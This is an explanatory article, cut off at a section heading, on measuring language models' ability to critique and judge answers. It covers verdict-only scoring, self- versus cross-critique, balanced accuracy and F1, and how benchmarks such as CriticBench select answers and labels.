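# Whether language models can critique and judge the correctness of a given answer

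## What it means to critique an answer and to judge it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can examine existing answers as well as produce their own. The model receives a question and a proposed answer, and writes a critique explaining what is wrong with the answer, if anything, and why. It then gives a verdict, correct or incorrect. A computer can instantly compare a verdict with a known label, but grading a critique takes a reader who understands the problem. Many tests therefore score only the verdict, and their designers treat that score as a measure of the critique too.

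*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a school problem about razors. A pack of four razors costs $4, a sale gives a second pack free with the first, and the buyer, Heather, has a $2 coupon. The problem is to find the cost of each razor if she takes two packs. The answer to be judged is 75 cents, on the reasoning that two packs at $4 make $8, the coupon brings that down to $6, and $6 buys eight razors. The model's critique points out that the second pack is free. Heather pays $4 less the coupon, or $2, so each razor costs 25 cents. The model correctly gives the verdict "incorrect".

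Here are three more critiques of the 75-cent answer, all of them invented for illustration:

- **Critique A.** "The sale makes the second pack free, but the answer charges for both. Heather pays $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each. Incorrect."
- **Critique B.** "Heather can use the coupon on each pack, so the answer should have taken off $4. Each razor costs 50 cents. Incorrect."
- **Critique C.** "Seventy-five cents looks like too much for a razor on sale. Incorrect."

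Critique A identifies the real flaw. The objection in critique B is false, because Heather has one coupon, and anyone who acted on it would replace one wrong price with another. Critique C contains only a suspicion, with no specific error to fix. Only critique A is sound, meaning that its objections are real and justify its verdict, but a test that scores only verdicts gives all three full marks. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that verdict scoring has this problem in general, because a model can correctly predict whether an answer is right without offering a useful analysis of it. How much this matters in practice depends on how often models write critiques like B and C, which only experiments can show.

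Models now do much of the checking of other models' work. They grade benchmarks and filter candidate answers before anyone uses them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a specially trained critic to grade mathematical proofs. Models also supply training rewards when simple rules can't score the answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes one network that both writes the answers and judges them. Models also help people check work that is hard to check alone. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025.

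### The generator and the critic

The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the critic is the model that critiques it and gives the verdict. Many papers call the generator a solver or policy model, and the critic a verifier or judge. In the razor example, Google's PaLM-2-L filled both roles, which is called self-critique. When a model judges another model's answer, this is called cross-critique. Programmers encounter cross-critique in everyday work, and *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) studies the case where one model drafts code and another inspects it.

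A model's scores for critiquing its own answers and for critiquing other models' answers are not interchangeable. As Tang and colleagues note, a model critiquing itself has the same knowledge and biases it had when answering, so if it overlooked the free pack the first time, it may well overlook it again. The measurements mostly support this. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own outputs than on those of other models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that a critic helps users least when it is the same model that generated the answer, and most when it comes from a different model family.

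Shared blind spots may be only part of the reason. Lu and colleagues searched the generators' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They suspect that a model that has already checked its work while solving a problem gains little from a second check.

### Reasoning before the verdict

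A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final output. For the razor problem, it would include the number of packs Heather pays for, the coupon, and the division by eight. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a simple way to obtain one. The user puts a few examples with step-by-step solutions into the prompt, and a sufficiently large model writes similar steps for the new question.

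Luo and colleagues prompted models with examples that first analyze an answer and then judge it. The critique in their tests is therefore a chain of thought that ends in a judgment, as the solution to a math problem ends in a number. They use this parallel to justify scoring only the judgment.

Newer models rarely need the examples. Their developers train them to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful outputs more likely. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* offer three settings: "Non-think" for quick replies, "Think High" for slower analysis, and "Think Max", which adds an instruction to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. The developers trained each setting with its own length penalty and limit on how much text the model could handle.

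A critic of this type produces long reasoning, a critique meant for a reader, and a verdict, and these may not agree. A model could account for the free pack in its reasoning but leave it out of the critique, and its verdict would still be right.

### Where the correct labels come from

To score a verdict, someone must already know whether the answer is correct. The easiest way to find out is to compare the answer with a reference. Luo and colleagues did this for school mathematics, where a program compares two numbers, and for multiple-choice questions, where it compares the chosen option with the answer key. For code, they used unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the output.

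Proofs have no final number to match, so experts must read them. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems, and the work took over 500 hours with three rounds of review. Kong and colleagues had experts examine 888 model-written proofs in full and separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation.

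Each method can mislabel an answer. Unit tests check only the inputs they contain. Matching ignores the working, and as Pandit and colleagues point out, a correct final answer is necessary for a correct solution but does not guarantee one. In another invented answer to the razor problem, one pack costs $4, the coupon brings it to $2, and a pack holds eight razors, so each razor costs 25 cents. The two mistakes cancel out, so a matching program labels the answer correct, and a critic that spots both mistakes and rejects the answer is marked wrong.

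Expert graders examine the working, but they can apply different standards. Pandit and colleagues fail a solution if any step is wrong, while the scheme in *AdvancedMathBench* tolerates small repairable slips, so the same proof could pass one and fail the other. Experts also make mistakes. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the human graders of one large proof collection were right 90.4% of the time. OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b already matched 87.67% of the labels in that collection's test set. Errors in the human labels leave little room to measure better performance, so the test set is poorly suited to telling strong critics apart.

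### Two kinds of error, and how to average them

A critic can make two kinds of error. Accepting the 75-cent answer is a false acceptance, and rejecting an answer of 25 cents with proper working is a false rejection. Papers usually call these false positives and false negatives, which can be confusing because "positive" means different things in different papers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models checking their own answers to questions about medical images, "positive" means that the critic accepts the answer, whatever the patient's condition. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) deals partly with safety tests, where a "positive" is a response that breaks the rules. Plainer names avoid this confusion. Accuracy on correct answers is the share of correct answers that the critic accepts, and accuracy on wrong answers is the share of wrong answers that it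 rejects.

Write *r* for accuracy on correct answers, *w* for accuracy on wrong answers, and *p* for the proportion of answers that are correct. Then:

- Verdict accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*
- Balanced accuracy = (*r* + *w*) / 2, the arithmetic mean
- Balanced F1 = 2 × *r* × *w* / (*r* + *w*), the harmonic mean

Only verdict accuracy depends on *p*, which is a serious defect when the generator is strong. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card published that February, reports a score of 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The table compares three imaginary critics judging 100 answers of about that quality, 94 correct and 6 wrong.

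| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on wrong answers | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 94% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin (on average) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects 4 of the 6 wrong answers and 8 of the 94 correct ones | 90% | 91.5% | 66.7% | 79.1% | 77.1% |

When 94% of the answers are correct, a critic that accepts every answer has a verdict accuracy of 94%. A critic that catches two thirds of the errors but also rejects some correct answers has an accuracy of 90%. If half the answers were wrong, the first critic's accuracy would be 50% and the second's would be 79%.

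The same reversal happens with real judges. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, while the one with 85% accuracy caught 76%.

Balanced accuracy cannot separate the coin from the critic that accepts everything, since both score 50%. Balanced F1 can, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. Pandit and colleagues give an extreme case. When they asked the model Llama-3.3-70B to name the first wrong step in a solution, or to say that there was none, its balanced accuracy was 49.44 and its balanced F1 was 2.50. Those two figures fit together only if the model scored about 98% on one class of solutions and about 1% on the other. (The "F1" in ProcessBench, an earlier test of error-finding, is this same harmonic mean. The ordinary F1 of statistics is a different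 quantity and does depend on *p*.)

When a critic grades a benchmark, the arithmetic mean of *r* and *w*, or balanced accuracy, determines how much the grades shrink the difference between two generators. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by *r* + *w* − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Kong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 96.4% of valid proofs and 37.9% of invalid ones, which gives a multiplier of 0.34, so a true gap of ten points would be measured as about 3.4 points. This calculation assumes that the critic's error rates are the same for both generators. That is doubtful if one generator is the critic itself or a model from the same family, because Lu and colleagues found that strong models are more likely to accept wrong answers from those sources.

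Filtering depends on another measure, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu and colleagues show that when a user draws answers from a generator until the critic accepts one, the accuracy of the output approaches this share with enough draws. In the table, the critic that accepts everything leaves the share at 94%. The critic that catches four errors accepts 88 answers, of which 86 are correct, raising the share to 97.7%.

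Which of the two kinds of error is worse also depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some real bugs to reduce false alarms, reasoning that programmers bypass a noisy reviewer. For the automated checks that score a model's code during training, they did the opposite and accepted false alarms to catch more mistakes. A single average doesn't show this choice, so a report on a critic is more useful when it gives *r* and *w* separately.

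Even a fair average of the two can reward a critic for detecting something other than correctness, because correct and wrong answers may also differ in other ways. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that calls a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", correct if the text contains a row of three dashes, and incorrect otherwise. The rule agreed with 65.07% of the expert labels and beat GPT-4.1, though it gives only verdicts and writes no critique. It works because models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

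## Definitions of critique ability

Luo and colleagues define critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". A flaw might be a wrong calculation in a math problem or a syntax error in a program. They defined the term because earlier papers used "critique" for many kinds of output without saying what it meant. Later papers have mostly added to their definition.

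Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, join critique to correction. A model has to identify the problems in an answer and then propose suitable changes, and their test scores both its verdict and its revised answer. (The test that Luo and colleagues built is also called CriticBench, and the two are easy to confuse.)

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, count four abilities:

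- **Feedback:** analyzing one answer in writing and giving it a quality score.
- **Comparison:** saying which of two answers is better, and why.
- **Correction:** revising an answer, with or without feedback.
- **Meta-feedback:** rating a piece of feedback. This is close to meta-verification, which means checking whether the flaws named in a critique exist and justify its verdict.

A model can be good at feedback (judging answers) but very poor at meta-feedback (judging critiques). Lan and colleagues correlated models' scores with human scores, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. InternLM2-20B, an open Chinese model, reached 58.61 when it scored answers but only 3.95 when it scored critiques, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4-turbo reached about 63 on both.

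Tang and colleagues define a good critique by its effect: it should lead to a better answer.

### The gaps between generating, discriminating and critiquing

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI paper, had already drawn finer distinctions. It describes models trained to summarize some aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary contains flaws, write a critique that identifies a flaw, judge whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewrite a summary to address a critique. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

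Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that can tell that an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a person. To compare these abilities, they measured each one by the quality of the answers it produces:

- **G (generation)** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **D (discrimination)** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and picks the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
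- **C (critique)** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and critiques both, a person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique wins.

The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C. As an invented example, suppose a generator is right half the time. Two independent answers are both wrong a quarter of the time, so a perfect choice between them would be right 75% of the time. If choices based on the model's own judgments are right 70% of the time and choices based on its critiques are right 60% of the time, the GD gap is 20 points, the GC gap is 10 and the CD gap is 10. On this reading, the CD gap represents flaws the model can detect but can't convey to a person.

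In the experiments, the CD gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle about making a logical formula true. It was negative for addition and for a reading-comprehension test. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, as they acknowledge. A model might recognize the style of a human writer whose summaries tend to be poor and reject a summary without knowing of any flaw in it, which would inflate D. In the other direction, a person checks the critiques before they count towards C, so the model can offer doubtful objections and leave the person to discard the bad ones.

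The required critique also differed between tasks within the same paper. For addition, the model had to name a wrong digit and give the right one. For 3-SAT, it only had to name a part of the formula that the answer did not satisfy. For reading comprehension, it had to say which question had the wrong answer and supply the right one, but it did not have to explain why.

### Five acts within a critique

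The definitions mix at least five acts. The table shows each of them for the 75-cent answer to the razor problem.

| Act | What the critic might write |
|---|---|
| Giving a verdict | "Incorrect." |
| Noticing that something is wrong | "That price doesn't look right." |
| Locating the flaw | "The problem is in the line that charges 2 × $4." |
| Explaining the flaw | "The second pack is free, so she pays for only one." |
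| Correcting the answer | "She pays $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each." |

A critic that rejects every answer will give the right verdict on all the wrong ones without identifying any flaws. A critic can also identify a flaw and still give the wrong verdict. For example, it may point out that an answer ignores a sale mentioned in the question, then conclude that the sale probably doesn't apply.

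A model can notice a flaw without locating it, as the vague suspicion in the table shows. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found something close to the reverse, where a model locates a flaw without noticing it. They tested 15 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on pairs of medical notes that differed in one sentence. That sentence was correct in one note and contained an error, such as the wrong bacterium, in the other. Each model saw one note at a time, cited its evidence and said whether the note contained an error.

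Models often flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version. In most of these cases, they cited the faulty sentence when they read the faulty note, so on a test with only faulty notes they would have scored as correct on both verdict and location. But since they also flagged the corrected note, they had apparently found the medically important sentence without being able to tell whether it was wrong. These models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do better.

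Locating a flaw is also different from explaining it. A critic could point to the flawed line, 2 × $4 − $2 = $6, but wrongly blame the arithmetic. In a long proof, it could correctly explain that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove, but fail to find the step where this happens. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice faulty requests for recommendations, scores how well they identify the cause of the problem. A model earns two points for stating the core cause, one for noticing a problem but giving an incomplete or imprecise reason, and none if it fails to detect the problem.

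A critic may also understand a flaw but be unable to fix it. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit of 48 cases where GPT-6 Astra reported an error in a model's reasoning and proposed a repair. A second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of the errors but accepted only 33 of the 42 repairs. Lin and colleagues found a larger shortfall in older models. When they applied GPT-4's corrections only to wrong answers, accuracy rose from 48.37% to 74.80%, which means that GPT-4 repaired about half of them.

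A model can correct a mistake without explaining it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought, and the models sometimes reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. A critic can also ignore the given answer and solve the problem from scratch, a shortcut that Tang and colleagues tried to block in their test.

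Training results support the distinction between judging and correcting. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to judge an answer "discriminability" and the ability to give useful feedback "helpfulness". A critic rewarded only for the revised answers that followed its critiques gave better feedback, but its verdicts remained poor. Depending on the exact reward, it became too willing either to leave answers alone or to change them. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports a similar result for critics of generated web pages, where training on both abilities worked better than training on either alone.

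### Hard cases for the definitions

Some answers are right for the wrong reasons, like the 25-cent razor price that came from two mistakes canceling out. Lin and colleagues give a real example. The question asks when two machines will have made 10 yo-yos in total if one makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other makes one every 9 minutes. The correct choice is C, 36 minutes. A model calculated 120 minutes and then wrote "C) 120". Matching the letter against the answer key marks this as correct, but GPT-4 and a human reviewer both judged it wrong, and Lin and colleagues used that judgment as the label.

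A critic that rejects the yo-yo answer has identified a flaw, as Luo and colleagues require, but it would be marked wrong under their labels, which are based on whether the final answer matches the correct one. They made such cases rarer by selecting answers with more reasoning steps, which are more often correct. Scoring the revised answer doesn't help here, because the right choice is C both before and after the critique.

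A real flaw may also be harmless. For example, an answer to the razor problem might reach 25 cents by sound working but wrongly call the buyer Hannah. Saunders and colleagues ask whether an answer contains any flaws, so a strict critic should say yes, but a critic asked whether the answer is correct should still accept it. The quality scores that Lan and colleagues use avoid this conflict because a critic can take off a fraction of a point.

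Now suppose the critic writes, "The buyer's name is Heather, not Hannah. Incorrect." It has noticed, located, explained and corrected a real flaw, but its verdict is wrong. The critique is unsound because the objection, though true, does not justify the verdict. Verdict scoring correctly marks the critic down, whereas a test that checked only whether the objection was true would give it full marks.

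A definition based on identifying flaws is hardest to apply to an answer that has none. The critic has nothing to locate, explain or correct, and can at best check the answer and accept it. Saunders and colleagues separated this decision from writing the critique. Their models had to critique even a perfect answer, and a separate score indicated whether a critique was worth requesting. They warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. A full definition of critique ability therefore has to include refraining from faulting correct answers. About half of the answers in a balanced test are correct, and on those the test measures only whether the critic avoids rejecting them.

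### A critique's strength and its correctness

Many philosophical questions have no known correct answer to check against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can agree on the quality of an argument even when they disagree about the conclusion. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, including 946 from Emery Cooper.

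The raters used seven scales, each from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism.
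- **Single issue:** whether it keeps to one objection.
- **Overall:** the quality of the critique as a whole, starting from strength × centrality and adjusting for insight, clarity and errors.

A critique's strength and correctness can vary almost independently. Adding a false claim to a very strong critique lowers its correctness but normally leaves its strength unchanged. A critique that makes only very weak claims can be entirely true and have no strength. The only link between the two is that a critique with no correct statements always has zero strength.

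The rubric separates a critique's correctness from its strength, which is how much it hurts the position, and the ratings also show this separation. In one example, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters largely agreed that the critique was correct, scoring it between 0.75 and 0.87, but their scores for strength ranged from 0.20 to 0.70.

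Strength is also hard to separate from centrality. For a critique of approval voting, an election system in which voters may choose several candidates, four raters gave strengths from 0.55 to 0.94, but their products of strength and centrality ranged only from about 0.21 to 0.34. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare models with people.

A test that scored only verdicts would give equal scores to another pair of critiques. Both address an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The verdict in both critiques is that the derivation fails. The objection in one is that the first premise contains the word "ought", but that premise only reports what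 someone believes. The objection in the other is that the second premise amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the critique of the first premise overall scores of 0 to 0.05, and the critique of the second premise 0.95 to 1.

Claude Opus 4 made the mistake that the raters avoided and gave the critique of the first premise an overall score of 0.9. Among the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5 was best at ranking critiques of the same position. Its error, weighted by how far apart the human ratings were, was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Extra reasoning made little difference. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112.

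People still agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with them. On a measure that combines the scales, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Even GPT-5's score may overstate its ability to judge critiques. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' long ones are almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by responding to style.

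### What a bare verdict can establish

A single correct verdict does not show that the critic noticed, located or explained a flaw, or that it could correct one.

A large set of verdicts can provide evidence that a model notices errors if the answers come in matched pairs. Zhang and Beheshti count a pair as a success only when the model flags the faulty note and accepts the correct one. A model that flags everything succeeds on no pairs, and random guessing succeeds on 25%. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than chance. Since the notes in a pair differ in only one sentence, a model that succeeded on nearly all pairs would have to be responding to that sentence. Its verdicts wouldn't show whether it could identify the sentence, explain the error, or correct it.

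## Tests that score only the verdict

Luo and colleagues wanted a test of critique that could cover new tasks without needing human readers. In their benchmark, CriticBench, the critic analyzes an answer and ends with a fixed phrase containing its verdict. A program finds the phrase and compares the verdict with the label. They chose not to check whether the analysis was right, citing evidence about chain-of-thought prompting.

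A program can score verdicts automatically, with little labor, and objectively, since it gives the same result every time it scores the same text. In one study, each critic judged 3,234 answers eight times, which comes to almost 26,000 critiques per model. At two minutes each, one person would need more than 860 hours to read them.

Lin and colleagues, whose benchmark has the same name, also measured critique by the verdict. They argue that detailed grading criteria suit only particular tasks, that reliable human grades are expensive, and that GPT-4 makes mistakes as a grader and can't be used to evaluate itself. These practical reasons would hold even if verdicts were a poor measure of critiques. They also argue that the most important part of critiquing reasoning is judging whether it contains errors. A verdict may be enough for someone filtering answers, but a programmer repairing code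 also needs to know where the error is.

Lan and colleagues accepted more of the cost. They collected a large number of annotated critiques as references, so that GPT-4 could grade new critiques against them. (Their benchmark, too, was at first named CriticBench.)

### From 780,000 answers to about 3,000

Luo and colleagues took questions from three existing datasets. GSM8K contains school math problems, including the one about razors. HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. Five sizes of PaLM-2 and a version specialized for code answered each question 64 times, or 100 times for HumanEval, which produced about 780,000 usable answers.

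Many wrong answers in such a pool have obvious errors, which even a weak critic can catch, so Luo and colleagues looked for convincing ones. For each question and generator, they kept one correct answer and one wrong answer, drawing the wrong one from the attempts that gave the most common wrong result. If 40 of 100 attempts give one wrong number and 10 give another, the wrong answer comes from the 40. Programs can't be grouped this way, so for code they chose the wrong answer from the programs that passed the most unit tests but failed at least one.

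They also favored answers with more reasoning, partly because longer wrong answers tend to be more convincing. These steps reduced the pool to about 15,000. They then dropped the two smallest generators from the main test and removed questions that were too easy or too hard. The final set has 1,136 answers to math problems, 1,082 programs and 1,016 answers to TruthfulQA questions. Exactly half of each group is correct.

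### Certainty score and correctness rate

To find questions of moderate difficulty, they counted how often a model gave each answer to the same question. Let *a* be the count for its most common answer and *b* the count for its second most common. Let *c* be the count for the correct answer and *m* the count for the most common wrong one. Then:

- Uncertainty rate = *b* / *a*
- Certainty score = −log(*b* / *a*)
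- Correctness rate = *c* / *m*

When the top two answers tie, the uncertainty rate is 1 and the certainty score is 0. The certainty score rises as the model settles on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The correctness rate, which requires an answer key, is above 1 when the most common answer is correct and below 1 when it is wrong.

The published values for the razor problem are a correctness rate of 0.93 and a certainty score of 0.11. The counts behind them are not published, but the values would fit if 25 of the 64 attempts gave 25 cents, 27 gave 75 cents, and the other 12 were spread across other answers. The uncertainty rate and the correctness rate would then both be 25/27, or 0.93, and the certainty score would be −log₂(25/27), or 0.11. Counts of 26 and 28 would fit equally well. The base of the logarithm is also an inference, but a safer one, because a natural logarithm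 would give 0.08 and another published example, with a correctness rate of 16 and a certainty score of 4, matches base 2.

Luo and colleagues kept math questions with a correctness rate between about 0.35 and 1.41, and TruthfulQA questions between about 0.35 and 2.83. The example with a rate of 16 is a TruthfulQA question, and they don't explain why it falls outside this range. For code, they used the ratio of correct to incorrect programs and removed only questions where it was above 1, because HumanEval has too few problems to remove the hardest ones too.

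This selection helps separate strong critics from weak ones, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often a critic errs on ordinary answers. It may also put PaLM-2 at a disadvantage as a critic, because PaLM-2's own answers to these questions were divided.

### What the models of 2023 scored

The critics were ChatGPT and several sizes of PaLM-2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2. Small and medium-sized models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on all three datasets. The largest PaLM-2 did clearly better on math and TruthfulQA, but its accuracy on code was only 54.14%. Luo and colleagues concluded that critique ability appears only in large models.

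The researchers were not surprised by the low score on code, because even experts find it hard to judge a program without running it. Their prompt may also have lowered the score. It told critics to reject prohibitively slow programs, and included an example in which a program that correctly counts paths on a grid is rejected as inefficient. The labels came from unit tests, which a slow program can pass, so a critic could lose points by following the instructions.

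Self-critique on math improved with model size, but on TruthfulQA it stayed near chance at every size. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because the two kinds of wrong answer have different causes. A math error is often a slip that the model can catch by checking again, whereas a wrong answer on TruthfulQA often comes from a false belief that also affects how the model judges the answer.

PaLM-2 critics also judged answers to questions that had not been selected by difficulty. They were less accurate on questions where the model's own answers had disagreed with one another, so answers to harder questions were also harder to judge.

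### Filtering answers by self-check

A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a method called self-consistency. Luo and colleagues added a self-check before the vote, in which the model judges its own answers and discards those it rejects. To save computation, they used the self-check only when the vote was close. For PaLM-2 and ChatGPT, this meant that the second most common answer had more than half as many votes as the first (a certainty score below 1). For GPT-4, it meant more than a quarter as many (a score below 2).

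The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | Single answer | Vote among 64 answers | Vote after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM-2 | 80.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 96.2 |

Most of the improvement came from voting. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the self-check gained PaLM-2 about 18 problems and GPT-4 about five.

A weak critic can produce gains of this size. In the reconstructed razor vote, 75 cents wins by 27 to 25. If the critic rejected five of the 75-cent answers and two of the 25-cent ones, 25 cents would win by 23 to 22, even though the critic would have caught fewer than a fifth of the wrong answers.

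### The CriticBench of Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues tested 17 models on 3,825 answers to questions from 15 datasets. Eight models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families wrote the answers. The researchers did not search for convincing errors.

Automatic rules first labeled the answers, then GPT-4 checked the labels, and people settled the disagreements. This caught errors that unit tests had missed. One program was supposed to select the words of prime length from a sentence, but it checked only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7. It passed the tests, which contained no words of 11 letters, but the reviewers relabeled it as wrong. GPT-4 was also one of the critics being tested, so its part in the labeling may have given it a small advantage.

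Their score for critique is the ordinary F1 of statistics, applied to wrong answers. It is the harmonic mean of two numbers:

- **Precision:** the share of the critic's rejections that are justified.
- **Recall:** the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which is its accuracy on wrong answers.

This score favors critics that reject many answers. A critic that accepts everything gets 0. Since 51.63% of the answers are wrong, rejecting everything gets 68.1, while random guessing, the baseline Lin and colleagues used, gets 50.8. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86.04 and was the only one of 15 general-purpose models to beat 68.1. The next best, Mixtral-8×7b, scored 63.98. Two models trained specifically as critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, scored 65.29 and 61.11. A critic can score below 68.1 and still tell correct answers from wrong ones better than chance. For example,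 one that judged 65% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong answers accurately would score about 66.

Changes in how readily a model rejects answers can look like changes in ability. Vicuna-13b called 22.04% of the answers wrong and scored 40.99 with one prompt, but called only 4.8% wrong and scored 11.84 with another. Calculating from these figures shows that about 69% of its rejections were justified in both cases.

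The proportion of wrong answers also varies between the five domains. In the table, the second and fourth columns follow from the published results.

| Domain | Wrong answers | F1 of random guessing | F1 of rejecting everything | F1 of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.5% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 92.6 |
| Common sense | 44.0% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 34.5% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 90.8 |
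| Code | 62.9% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 91.4 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 34.0% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 63.5 |

Lin and colleagues found that models were worse at critiquing answers to tasks that depend on attention to detail, such as counting objects, than to tasks that depend on logic, such as code. The balance of right and wrong answers explains part of the difference, because even random guessing scores 15 points higher on code than on algorithmic tasks. But it can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better on symbolic reasoning than on algorithmic tasks, because the proportion of wrong answers is almost the same in both. Attention to detail doesn't explain this well either, since Lin and colleagues say both domains require it.

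Models that were better at answering questions were generally better at critiquing. On some individual questions, though, a model answered correctly and could correct the given answer but misjudged whether that answer was right. Some weaker models also judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model did, or better.

Collot and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by simulating 100,000 cases where someone had to choose one of three judges to rank five models. The judge with the highest F1 was the best of the three 61.7% of the time, compared with 67.5% when judges were chosen by accuracy and 75.2% by balanced accuracy.

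### How plausible the wrong answers are

How often a model catches wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 90% of the correct answers from either model, its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers would be 79% for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 53.5% for Qwen3-32B's.

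Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Strong generators tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Pandit and colleagues observed the same pattern with stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

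Question difficulty mainly affects accuracy on correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, the critics' own solutions are more often wrong, and 39.1% of false rejections in the hard group contained such a mistake. This is one possible explanation for the lower accuracy Luo and colleagues saw on uncertain questions. Their benchmark combines hard questions with convincing wrong answers, so it probably lowers accuracy on both correct and wrong answers.

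When a test's answers are selected by how certain models judged them, those models' scores can be almost fixed in advance. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built a hard test from answers on which five strong models had split three to two. At least two of the five must be wrong about each answer, so however good they are, their average accuracy can't be much above 60%, and it was about 61%. A model outside the five, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%. The hard test is also unbalanced. Because 709 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, rejecting every answer would score 70.9%, more than 12 of the 21 general-purpose models did.

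### Whether the critic sees a reference answer

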